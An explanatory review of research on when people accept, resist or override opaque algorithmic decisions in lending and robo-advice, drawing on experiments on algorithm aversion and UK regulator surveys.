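# Human acceptance of opaque algorithmic decisions in finance: trust, explanation and override

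## How financial firms use opaque models, and what counts as acceptance

Banks, lenders and investment firms use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what to charge, and what to recommend to savers. Some of these models are simple enough to fit on a page, but others combine hundreds of pieces of data in ways that neither customers nor the firm's own staff can follow. A model is opaque to someone who cannot tell why it gave its output. Acceptance means going along with that output when one could refuse, challenge or replace it. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and lawyers have all studied acceptance in finance, mostly through experiments on customers and bank staff and through records of past loans. A lender may gain little from a model that predicts defaults well if loan officers ignore it, and can lose money if they follow its mistakes.

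### From application to decision

Suppose a woman asks an online lender for a three-year loan of £8,000. The lender first gathers data about her. Her application form gives her income, rent and job. A credit bureau, a company that records people's debts and repayments, supplies her file and usually a credit score. Bednarz and Przhedetsky point out in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* that this score is only one input to a lender's own model. They cite reports of lenders also using college grades and the time of day a person applied.

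The lender has fitted its model to past loans with known outcomes. The model uses her data to estimate the probability that she will default, or stop repaying. Suppose the estimate is 16%.

A probability is not yet a decision, so the lender needs a cut-off. If it earns £900 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £5,100 on one that goes bad, its expected profit at default probability p is

(1 − p) × £900 − p × £5,100

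which reaches zero at p = 900 / 6,000, or 15%. At 16% the lender expects to lose £60, and a strict cut-off would mean refusal. A lender may prefer to treat cases near the line differently. This one might approve automatically below 13%, refuse automatically above 17%, and send everything between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loans. That is one form of human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person reviews the model's output or takes the final decision on it. The underwriter may hold soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data: a phone call might reveal that the applicant's temporary job is about to become permanent. If the underwriter then approves the loan against the model's recommendation, that is an override.

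A refused applicant may get a notice, and its content depends on where she lives. Bednarz and Przhedetsky note that United States law requires creditors to notify applicants of a refusal, while a British lender need not give reasons even to a customer who asks, though it must indicate which credit reference agency it used, if any. American notices commonly include reason codes, which are short standard statements of the main factors behind the decision. The applicant may also be able to ask for a review. Only people who know they can ask, and take the trouble to do so, get this review, whereas the lender chooses which cases go to an underwriter before the decision.

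A robo-adviser, a service that recommends or manages investments by algorithm, follows much the same steps. The data come from a questionnaire about the investor's age, goals, time horizon and tolerance for losses. An algorithm turns the answers into a risk score, which is used in the same way as the default probability in lending. Thresholds on that score determine the investor's portfolio, such as 60% shares and 40% bonds for one band and 80% shares for the next. The investor then receives the recommendation, with or without reasons, and approves, changes or ignores it. The main difference is that the investor, unlike a loan applicant, makes the final decision, at least until handing over an account for the service to manage.

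Researchers have also tested human review of algorithmic advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) contrast Wealthfront, which sells fully automated advice, with Vanguard Personal Advisor, which adds access to human experts. In their field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, a machine learning model produced advice on investing in personal loans. Bankers saw this advice and had the final say over a second version, and the researchers passed both versions on to customers.

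### Complexity, secrecy and silence

Opacity has three sources, and all three can be present when a firm refuses a customer. The first is the complexity of the model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting models made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than any other type. These models add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. An analyst can read any one tree, but nobody can follow several hundred at once to see why they add up to a particular prediction.

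Secrecy is a separate matter, in which somebody could describe the model but chooses not to, often under the protection of trade secrecy law. Bednarz and Przhedetsky give the example of FICO, one of the best-known credit scoring companies, which publishes the five categories behind its score and the weight of each. Consumers still cannot see what counts as good or bad behaviour within a category such as payment history. The cut-off in the example above is a single number that anyone could understand, but a lender may well keep it secret because applicants who knew it could shape their applications around it.

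The remaining source of opacity is non-disclosure. The firm may have a clear and harmless explanation but not send it, or may not mention that a model was involved. A British borrower who is refused without being told why faces this kind of opacity even if the lender uses only a points table.

Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. A simpler model won't help an applicant who never gets a letter explaining the decision, nor will a better letter help a bank's risk manager whose software supplier won't reveal how it built the product. Bednarz and Przhedetsky argue that corporate secrecy and consumer rights cannot coexist, and that legal duties to explain will rarely help where AI is used, because these systems use too many features of a person for any feedback to mean much. Their argument is a legal one based on examples, which do not fully support the second claim. A model may use 500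 inputs, while five of them account for most of the gap between an applicant and approval. Experiments can test whether people are better off being told about those five.

### What firms report about their own models

Opacity also affects the firms. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), again a joint survey with the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Firms took part voluntarily, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 86% of respondents were using AI.

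More than half of the AI systems that UK financial firms consider most important now come from third parties, though firms say they understand these systems less well than the ones they build. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI they had developed themselves, while 24% claimed it for third-party AI. For the third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Third-party products made up 39% of all reported systems. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning that they have a large impact on the business and its customers, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

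The 2024 edition covered 118 firms, of which 34% reported "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used and 46% reported only partial understanding. The question was worded differently from the earlier one, so the two results can't be used to show a trend. Both are also self-assessments. A firm may claim deep knowledge because its data scientists know how they built a model, even if its underwriters can't explain why the model turned down a particular applicant.

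The published 2026 figures on automation concern AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms in the full survey had deployed agents, and 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Another 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

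The 2024 survey counted uses of AI rather than firms, and found some automated decision-making in 55% of uses and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. The two figures of 2% therefore measure different things, and neither is a share of decisions. A single credit model counts as one use, yet it may be used to decide thousands of applications a week, and a conventional model with an automatic cut-off would probably not count as an agent. Neither set of figures gives the number of British loan applications refused without a human seeing them.

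### Who accepts, and what they are accepting

Applicants, investors and staff have very different powers when they deal with these models. An applicant cannot choose the lender's model, but she can decline to apply, reject an offer, ask for a review, complain or go elsewhere. If she does none of these, she may find the decision fair, or she may not know she can contest it. An investor risks his own money and can turn down any recommendation, facing only the consequences of that choice. Loan officers, underwriters and advisers use the model on other people's behalf, and their employer may want a written reason for every override and may count how many each of them makes.

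A finding about one group is weak evidence about another, and researchers have studied some groups more than others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, from finance and many other fields, that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty of the experiments used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

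Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the observed degree to which the person's final decision follows the model. Acceptance is the broader act of going along with the model when the person had some alternative. An underwriter may distrust a model but follow it every time because overriding it takes an hour of paperwork. An investor may praise a robo-adviser in a survey without moving her savings to it. Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent experiments that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

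This affects how to read opinion surveys, which record what people say about themselves. Research for the FCA surveyed an online panel in April 2026 to learn how British consumers' attitudes and reported behaviour vary as AI tools move from supporting decisions to acting on consumers' behalf. Someone who tells a panel that she would never let software move her money might well leave an automatic service running once a bank had switched it on.

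### Measuring reliance

Many experiments use what psychologists call a judge-advisor system. A person makes a decision, sees the advice, and decides again. When the decision is a number, researchers can compute the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an investor plans to put £2,000 into a fund, a robo-adviser recommends £5,000, and she settles on £3,500. Her weight on advice is (3,500 − 2,000) / (5,000 − 2,000) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the recommendation. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it in full. The measure can give extreme values when the initial plan is close to the advice. If she had first planned £4,900 and ended at £5,300, the formula would give 4 for a change of only £400. If her plan had matched the advice exactly, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined.

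That last problem makes the formula nearly useless for yes-or-no decisions. If approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the denominator is zero whenever the officer's first view matches the model's recommendation, and the result can only be 0 or 1 when they differ. Researchers therefore report an alignment rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation.

Alignment also has a weakness, because it counts agreement that would have occurred anyway. If an officer and a model initially agree on 80 of 100 applications, and the officer then switches to the model's answer on 5 of the other 20, alignment is 85%, even though she changed her mind in only a quarter of the cases where they had disagreed. A randomised comparison avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues had each customer make initial decisions, then randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI, from a banker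 and the AI together, or from a banker and the AI but labelled as human advice. Prior agreement should be about equal across the groups, so a difference in alignment reflects the source or the content of the advice.

The two-step design is also less realistic. An underwriter will often see the model's score together with the file, and someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly.

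### When following the model is a mistake

None of these measures shows whether the person was wise to follow. For that, researchers need to know whether the model was right.

| | Person follows the model | Person departs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate departure |

Under-reliance can come from algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human judgement, including one's own, over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Over-reliance can come from complacency or from a belief that the system's decisions must be better.

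If a model gives the right answer on 900 of 1,000 loan applications, an officer who always follows it is also right 900 times. A second officer follows it on 880 of the 900 good recommendations and 60 of the 100 bad ones, and so is right 920 times. A third follows it on 850 of the good ones and 90 of the bad ones, and is right 860 times. The second and third officers both follow the model 94% of the time, but the second is more accurate than the model alone and the third is less accurate. Pressing the second officer to accept every recommendation would result in 20 fewer correct decisions. More acceptance improves decisions only if the model is right in most of the extra cases accepted. Similarly, an officer's overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them fall on the model's errors, which is hard to achieve when nine recommendations in ten are right.

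The same holds for numerical advice, where the best weight is seldom 1. If a person's errors and the model's errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of

(variance of the person's errors) / (variance of the person's errors + variance of the model's errors)

If a person's estimates typically miss by 3 points and a model's typically miss by 1, she should give the model's estimate a weight of 3² / (3² + 1²), or 0.9. The weight should be 0.5 if she and the model are equally accurate.

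The table is harder to apply to real loans than to laboratory experiments. If a borrower defaults after the model put her risk at 5%, that does not prove the model wrong, because about one in twenty such borrowers should default. Analysts have to judge predictions over large groups and wait months or years for the outcomes. There is usually no outcome for people the lender refused, so a bank's records include the bad loans it made but not the applicants it turned away who would have repaid.

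## Why people resist decisions they cannot see into

An investor may turn down a robo-adviser's recommendation because she can't see how the algorithm arrived at it. Psychologists and economists have tested several other reasons. People may forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, want some control over the result, think that certain tasks need human judgement, or find it wrong for a machine to decide. A bank would need a different remedy for each. Explaining the model more clearly, for example, would do little for a customer who objects to having no say.

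Most of the experiments were not about finance, and in most of them the researchers told every participant equally little about how the model worked. If one group in such an experiment is much more willing to use the model than another, something other than opacity must explain the difference.

### Seeing the model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers. They predicted how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same data.

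The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each. Another made 15 predictions themselves, with the same feedback. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

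Participants who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though choosing it would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own predictions. The result held when participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both the model and a human make predictions saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

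Confidence ratings suggest why. In the first experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched it make predictions rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. People also expected far too much of the model. In the larger of the two airline experiments, those who had seen neither the model's predictions nor any of their own expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6 correctly.

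Opacity can't explain this pattern. Participants in every group knew only what data the model used and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it. Most of those who had no information about the model's performance were willing to use it, so they accepted an opaque model when they had not seen it err. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that transparency could either make people more comfortable with a model or put them off by making it obvious that the model will err, but they did not test this. Their evidence is weaker in the smaller airline experiment, where the drop in willingness to use the model was not statistically significant among people who had seen it outperform them.

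In finance, resistance that comes from seeing an algorithm's errors should depend on who can see them. An underwriter hears about approved loans that went bad, and an investor can watch a portfolio fall any day. Loan applicants rarely see a lender's record, so their objections probably have other causes.

### Wanting some control

In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let people change a model's predictions. They asked 288 participants to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions.

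A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed before they would choose the model. When they could not adjust its predictions, 47% chose it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%, which are statistically indistinguishable. Even those limited to 2 percentiles moved predictions by only 1.33 on average.

People who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions, because more of them used the model. A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasted once participants learned how far off the predictions had been. Those who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied with the process than those who had to use it unchanged, and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round.

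An adjustment of 2 percentiles gives a person almost no influence over the result and no information about how the model works. The participants seem to have wanted a say, and a very small one was enough. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred to use another participant's predictions when they could modify them, so the wish is not limited to algorithms.

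A robo-adviser can easily copy this arrangement by letting an investor change a recommended portfolio from 60% shares to 58%. A lender can't do the same for applicants. If it rejects anyone whose predicted default probability is above 15%, an applicant who could lower hers from 16% to 14% would be approving her own loan. Small adjustments have little effect on accuracy averaged over many predictions, but they can reverse a yes-or-no decision.

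### Tasks that seem to need a person

People's resistance to algorithms may also depend on the task. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, meaning that the answer depends on opinion or intuition rather than measurement. The evidence comes from four online studies with more than 1,400 participants and two online field studies with more than 56,000.

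Changing how people see a task can make them more willing to use an algorithm for it. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, reports that people were more likely to click on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice if the advertisement presented quantitative data as the best way to choose whom to date.

Researchers usually class buying shares as an objective task and recommending jokes as a subjective one. Lending is harder to classify. A credit analyst may see estimating the probability of default as an objective task, while an applicant who missed payments during a divorce may think a fair decision requires someone to listen to her. She would then be objecting that the model leaves out soft information, and she could object to a points table she fully understood for the same reason. Studies of applicants' sense of fairness test this more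 directly.

A stronger version of the same objection is that some decisions are morally off limits to machines. In *Robo-investment aversion*, Niszczota and Kaszás (2020) tested this on investments in five online experiments with 3,828 participants. In the second experiment, 1,231 people imagined that either a human fund manager or an algorithm could exclude companies from their pension fund. They rated how acceptable this was on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 3.45 for the human and 2.83 for the algorithm.

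Niszczota and Kaszás found that people accepted investment decisions less readily from an algorithm than from a human, and that this gap was narrower for morally controversial industries (0.47 standard deviations) than for ordinary ones (0.74). If people objected on moral grounds, the gap should have been wider for the controversial industries. In a third experiment, people who owned shares objected to the algorithm about as much as people who did not.

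Participants had nothing at stake when they gave these ratings. In the other two experiments, they chose either human forecasters or an algorithm to predict stock prices, and the results were less clear. When choosing the better forecaster earned a bonus, 52% chose the algorithm, although participants chose it less often for controversial stocks than for ordinary ones. When the researchers instead told participants that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well, 57% chose the humans, and the type of industry made no difference. Averaged over all five experiments, the preference for humans was 0.39 standard deviations. People appear to be wary of algorithms that invest, but only one of the five experiments linked this wariness to the morality of the investment.

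### Human deciders are opaque too

A loan applicant who asks for a human to decide her case can't see into the loan officer's mind. The officer may not know exactly why one file felt safer than another, and may make up a reason afterwards. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue in *The Human Black-Box* that people worry less about opacity in human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand these decisions better than algorithmic ones.

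One explanation is that people project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms. A customer can imagine how she would judge a loan application, perhaps by looking for a steady job and a plausible story, and assume that the loan officer did much the same. She has no similar picture of how a model made of several hundred decision trees reaches a decision. Psychologists often expose such illusions of understanding by asking people to rate how well they understand something, explain it in writing, and then rate their understanding again. Ratings tend to fall once people notice how little they could explain.

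In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report five experiments with 2,699 participants. People resisted medical AI partly because they felt they could not understand it, and partly because they wrongly believed they understood how doctors decide. This is the best evidence here that opacity itself causes resistance. But people might have resisted the same algorithm less if they had been more realistic about how well they understood doctors.

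Bonezzi and colleagues warn that holding algorithms to higher standards of transparency than less accurate humans may harm society. Young, a staff writer at the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, replies that this depends on the algorithms being more accurate, and that clear evidence of their accuracy would do more to convince a sceptical public. Young's point is strong in lending, where a refused applicant almost never learns how often the lender's model is right.

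People can also feel that they understand an algorithm better than they do. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better if they believed they could get an explanation of it, even when they did not read one. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A lender could therefore reduce resistance by linking to an explanation, even if nobody opened the link and the model stayed just as opaque.

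### Beliefs about ability and dislike of algorithms

Two customers may both prefer a human underwriter for quite different reasons. One thinks that humans make better decisions, and the other thinks that the algorithm is just as good but doesn't like dealing with it. Evidence of the model's accuracy might change the first customer's mind but not the second's. Most experiments can't separate the two. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a model that does, by adapting earlier work on gender discrimination. In slightly simplified notation:

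aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of the algorithm − dislike of the human)

w = precision of prior beliefs / (precision of prior beliefs + precision of the evidence)

Here the evidence is whatever the person can observe about the quality of the particular answer or decision, and w is the weight she still gives to her general beliefs about humans and algorithms. Suppose a customer rates the average quality of underwriters' decisions at 60 and of algorithms' at 50, and dislikes dealing with an algorithm as much as losing 2 points of quality. If she can't judge the decision in front of her at all, w is 1 and she prefers the human by 10 + 2 = 12 points. If the evidence is as precise as her prior beliefs, w is 0.5 and the preference falls to 7 points. If she can see the quality perfectly, w is 0 and only the 2 points of dislike remain.

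This gives opacity a more limited role than the obvious explanation does. Someone who can't tell why a model gave its output will usually find it harder to judge whether the output is good, so opacity should raise w and so magnify whatever she already believed. By the same formula, a customer who thought algorithms were better than underwriters would favour the algorithm more when she could see less of how it worked.

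Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 participants in the United Kingdom. Each judged whether the answers to five economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 per correct judgement. Some participants were told that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and some were told nothing about the source, though the answers were the same regardless. About half the participants got questions with a mathematical solution, and the others got policy questions, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis. On policy questions, the evidence should be less precise and beliefs about the source should count for more.

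Scores for answers labelled as human and answers labelled as AI did not differ significantly on either the policy or the mathematical questions. The score was the number of answers marked correct minus the number marked incorrect, so it ran from −5 to 5. On the policy questions, answers labelled as human scored 0.26 higher than those labelled as AI. The standard error of 0.33 implies a plausible range from about −0.4 to 0.9. Changing one answer from incorrect to correct moves the score by 2, so even the top of that range is less than half an answer out of five. On the mathematical questions, answers with either label scored about one point higher than answers with no label.

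The result doesn't settle the question, however. By Antoniou's own calculation, the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. Because it found no aversion, it also could not show whether beliefs or dislike would have been the cause. Participants judged answers they could read for themselves, and it is easier to accept such answers than to entrust one's savings to an algorithm.

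Some older experiments suggest that beliefs about ability do not fully explain why people choose humans over algorithms. In their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. The human was usually the participant, though, so people may have been attached to their own judgement. In the last experiment by Niszczota and Kaszás, the 57% who chose human forecasters were not choosing their own forecasts, and had read that humans and algorithms performed about equally well. But they had also read that accuracy might vary between industries, so they may still have believed that the humans would be more accurate.

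### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes show the opposite of algorithm aversion, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they didn't know how the algorithm worked. This suggests that opacity alone is not enough to cause resistance.

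Differences in design account for some of the conflict. Logg and colleagues measured how much weight participants gave to advice, so participants could follow the algorithm in part. The 2015 experiments made participants rely entirely on either the model's predictions or their own. In those experiments, more participants chose the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions than when it was their own. Experiments that compare an algorithm with the participant's own judgment, rather than with another adviser, partly measure the participant's self-confidence.

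In the 2015 experiments, aversion appeared mainly after people had seen the model make mistakes. Antoniou's review finds fairly consistent aversion in the early studies and mixed, null or opposite results in many later ones. Aversion is most likely when people have watched the algorithm make mistakes, must accept its output whole, and regard the task as subjective. Appreciation is more likely when the task looks like measurement and people can combine the advice with their own view. A refused loan applicant almost always has to accept the output whole, whereas an investor who receives a recommendation can usually adjust it. Experiments on investment choices with money at stake have also given mixed results.

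### What British consumers say

The FCA's survey of April 2026 is more recent than these experiments and is about finance, but it records only what people say they would do. The research company Yonder asked 5,026 British consumers about services that did not yet exist in the form described. Each person read about one of five services in three versions. Overall, 36% said they would definitely or probably use the version in which an AI makes recommendations, 30% the version in which it acts after asking permission each time, and 20% the version in which it acts on its own within goals the customer has set.

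| Service | AI recommends | AI acts with permission | AI acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |

None of the descriptions explained how the AI would reach its conclusions, so the decline can't be due to growing opacity. The decline fits the experiments on control better, although an AI that moves money also exposes the customer to larger losses than one that only makes suggestions. Everyone saw the versions in sequence and could tell that each gave the AI more power than the last, which may have exaggerated the decline. Current AI users were more willing at every level (48%, 40% and 28%). Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable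 with it may be more likely to use it.

Yonder also asked how concerned people were about 12 possible effects of AI in financial services. The most common worries were misuse of personal or financial data, which 68% rated as a high concern, and being left unprotected if something went wrong, at 67%. A smaller share, 55%, were highly concerned that it would become harder to understand how decisions about their finances are made. Only the risk of biased or unfair treatment ranked lower, at 42%.

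The answers were similar when people chose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their finances. The most common choice was clear rules protecting them if something went wrong (32%), followed by a proven record of accuracy and reliability (30%) and the option to leave or speak to a human at any point (22%). A clear understanding of how the AI makes decisions was chosen by 21%, but this overstates the interest in explanations because the same option mentioned what the AI does with the customer's data. Only 12% chose recommendations that were easy to understand and clearly explained, while 24% said that nothing on the list would persuade them.

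These answers may still understate the role of opacity. Customers who can't check a decision have more need of compensation when it turns out badly, so some people may have asked for protection because they did not expect to understand the AI. Many also misjudge the protection they have now. Only 40% of the people Yonder asked knew that they had no formal route to complain if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Among people who already used AI for their personal finances, 41% believed that they had one.

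## Whether investors follow algorithmic advice

Consumers' answers to the FCA's survey had no financial consequences for them. Experiments in which earnings depend on the choice give conflicting results. In some, investors choose an algorithm at least as readily as a human professional. In another, students mostly turned down a robo-adviser even though they knew it made the best possible choice. The results conflict less if we separate the decision to let anyone else choose from the decision about whom to trust with the choice.

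### Deciding alone or handing over

Filiz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, gave 160 students at a German university four investment tasks in April 2022. In the simplest, two kinds of share each paid a dividend of 8 or 0 with equal probability, independently of each other, and each student chose a portfolio of two shares. The student earned the portfolio's dividend divided by its variance, so steadier portfolios earned more. Two shares of the same kind pay 16 or 0, for an average of 8 and a variance of 64. One of each kind also pays 8 on average, but with a variance of 32, so the expected payment is twice as high. In the last two tasks the shares always rose and fell together, so mixing them gave no protection and the best choice was to buy only the steadier one.

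Students could solve each of four tasks themselves or delegate it to a robo-adviser. The instructions said that the robo-adviser took all the relevant information into account in the best possible way. Students delegated 258 of 640 decisions, or 40%. The 34 students who always delegated had an expected payment of €8.13, compared with €6.36 for the 53 who never did. Students saw no results until they had finished all four tasks, so they can't have been reacting to the robo-adviser's mistakes, as people did in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

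Filiz and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the students' only alternative to the algorithm was to decide for themselves, so their refusals partly reflect self-confidence. Some of that confidence was justified. In 137 of the 382 decisions they made alone, students found the best portfolio and so lost nothing by refusing help. In the other 245, or 38% of all decisions, they did worse.

Half of the students chose on behalf of another participant, who would learn who had chosen for them and could ask for reasons. These students took more care. When they did not delegate, they found the best portfolio 41% of the time, compared with 30% among students choosing for themselves. They could have avoided any blame by delegating, but they did so no more often than the others (40% against 41%).

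In another experiment with German students, run in 2019 or earlier, participants could not choose to decide alone. In each session, the student who did best on a test of numeracy and financial knowledge became the fund manager. The rest chose whether their earnings would depend on this manager's investments or on an algorithm's. When the fees were equal, 56% chose the algorithm at first and 63% in the last of ten rounds. When the fees differed, more than 80% chose the cheaper option. Investors saw both the manager and the algorithm make mistakes, and they were no quicker to abandon the algorithm than the manager. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, say this experiment offers no strong evidence in either direction.

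*Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2019) combined the two decisions. In January and February 2019, 550 Swedish adults each made 25 choices about how to divide 100 kronor between assets whose payouts depended on a coin toss. The researchers then offered to replace each person's choices with those of one randomly assigned substitute: an algorithm, a finance professional who would earn the same return as the participant, or a finance professional paid a fixed fee of 200 kronor.

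People were most likely to delegate to the algorithm, then to the professional who shared their return, and least likely to delegate to the professional on a fixed fee. Those who chose to delegate were willing to pay about the same for each. People delegated more often if they had more trust in the algorithm or professional, or if they said they tended to blame others. Those whose own decisions had been better delegated less. Incentives mattered to these clients, and an algorithm may appeal partly because it earns no commission. The sample was unusual, however. Fewer than 7% of the adults invited finished the online experiment, which took about 45 minutes, and people who are wary of computers may have been less likely to take part.

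These experiments suggest that people often choose the algorithm when they must choose between it and another person, but that many would rather decide for themselves. A robo-adviser may therefore lose more customers who want to make their own decisions than customers who prefer a human adviser.

### Advice and automatic implementation

In the experiments above, delegating required an active choice. Lambrecht and colleagues tested what happens when the robo-adviser acts unless the investor objects. In May 2022, they recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and invited them to manage a £50 portfolio for ten weeks. The 742 who took part were in three randomly assigned groups. The first group had no robo-adviser. Investors in the second received a recommended portfolio each week but had to make the changes themselves. In the third, the robo-adviser made the changes automatically, and investors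 could override them.

The recommendations depended on each person's attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by having everyone choose between five gambles, ranging from a certain 760 points to a coin toss between 40 and 1,660. Investors could then put their money into a cash-like asset, which lost 10% a week, and up to three risky ones. One of the risky assets, D, was always worse than a mixture of the other three assets. Depending on the week's random draw, £100 in D became £120, £120 or £36, while £100 in the mixture would have become £123, £123 or £42. Investors could miss this, because D did better in two of the three cases when compared with one other asset at a time.

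Comparing final balances would mostly have rewarded luck and risk-taking. Lambrecht and colleagues instead calculated a certainty equivalent for each portfolio, which is the guaranteed sum that the investor should value as much as the risky portfolio. Let a be this value per pound for the portfolio an investor actually held in a given week, and b the value for the best portfolio she could have held. Over ten weeks, her loss from poor choices is

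(b₁ × b₂ × … × b₁₀ − a₁ × a₂ × … × a₁₀) × £50

Small mistakes add up. If the best portfolio is worth 92p per pound each week and an investor's own is worth 90p, she ends up £4.29 worse off over the ten weeks.

| | No robo-adviser | Advice only | Automatic, with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Weekly portfolio changes that improved on the previous holdings | 19% | 40% | 90% |
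| Portfolios that spread risk correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Share of money in asset D | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Investors holding only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

Advice alone reduced the average loss by £4.63, and automatic implementation reduced it by another £2.82. Both groups had the same algorithm and knew equally little about it, so the second reduction didn't come from better advice or a fuller explanation. Many investors in the advice-only group didn't make the recommended changes. In the automatic group, investors who did nothing got the recommended portfolio, so a high acceptance rate there isn't evidence of trust.

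About a third of the automatic group's visits to the website were to change the robo-adviser's allocation. The group moved further from the robo-adviser's recommendations after weeks in which every risky asset had lost money, and after asset D became available. One investor wrote to the researchers that D was clearly the most attractive choice and that the bot would be overruled from then on. In the advice-only group, neither the losses nor the arrival of D had a statistically significant effect.

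The figures for cash exaggerate the benefit. For the most cautious investors, the robo-adviser recommended keeping 93% in the cash-like asset from week 4 onwards, so holding 100% was only a small mistake. In the two groups without automatic implementation, all the money also started in that asset and stayed there until the investor acted. The losses in pounds are a better measure, although calculating them means assuming that a choice between five gambles measures a person's attitude to risk.

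About 80% of each group signed up for the ten weeks, whether or not they had heard that a robo-adviser would help them.

### Adding a banker to the advice

Yang and colleagues asked whether customers who had to act on algorithmic advice themselves would follow it more closely if a banker had been involved. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a large peer-to-peer lending platform. It predicted default from seven facts about each loan and borrower, such as the amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and job. It was right for 73% of loans not used in training.

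In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches of the German savings bank each rated the risk of ten loans on a seven-point scale and recommended for or against investing in each. They then saw a model's risk rating for each loan and could revise both answers. The average distance between their ratings and the model's fell from 1.4 points to 0.9, and the share of their recommendations that matched the model's rose from 59% to 70%. The revised recommendations were about as accurate as the model's.

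In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting the branches. The researchers excluded seven who gave the same answers throughout, leaving 130. For each of ten loans, customers chose whether to invest €100 or keep it, first without advice and then with it. A lottery determined who would be paid according to one of their decisions. The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from an AI, and 42 that it came from a banker working with an AI. The other 43 saw the same advice as those 42 but were told only about the banker.

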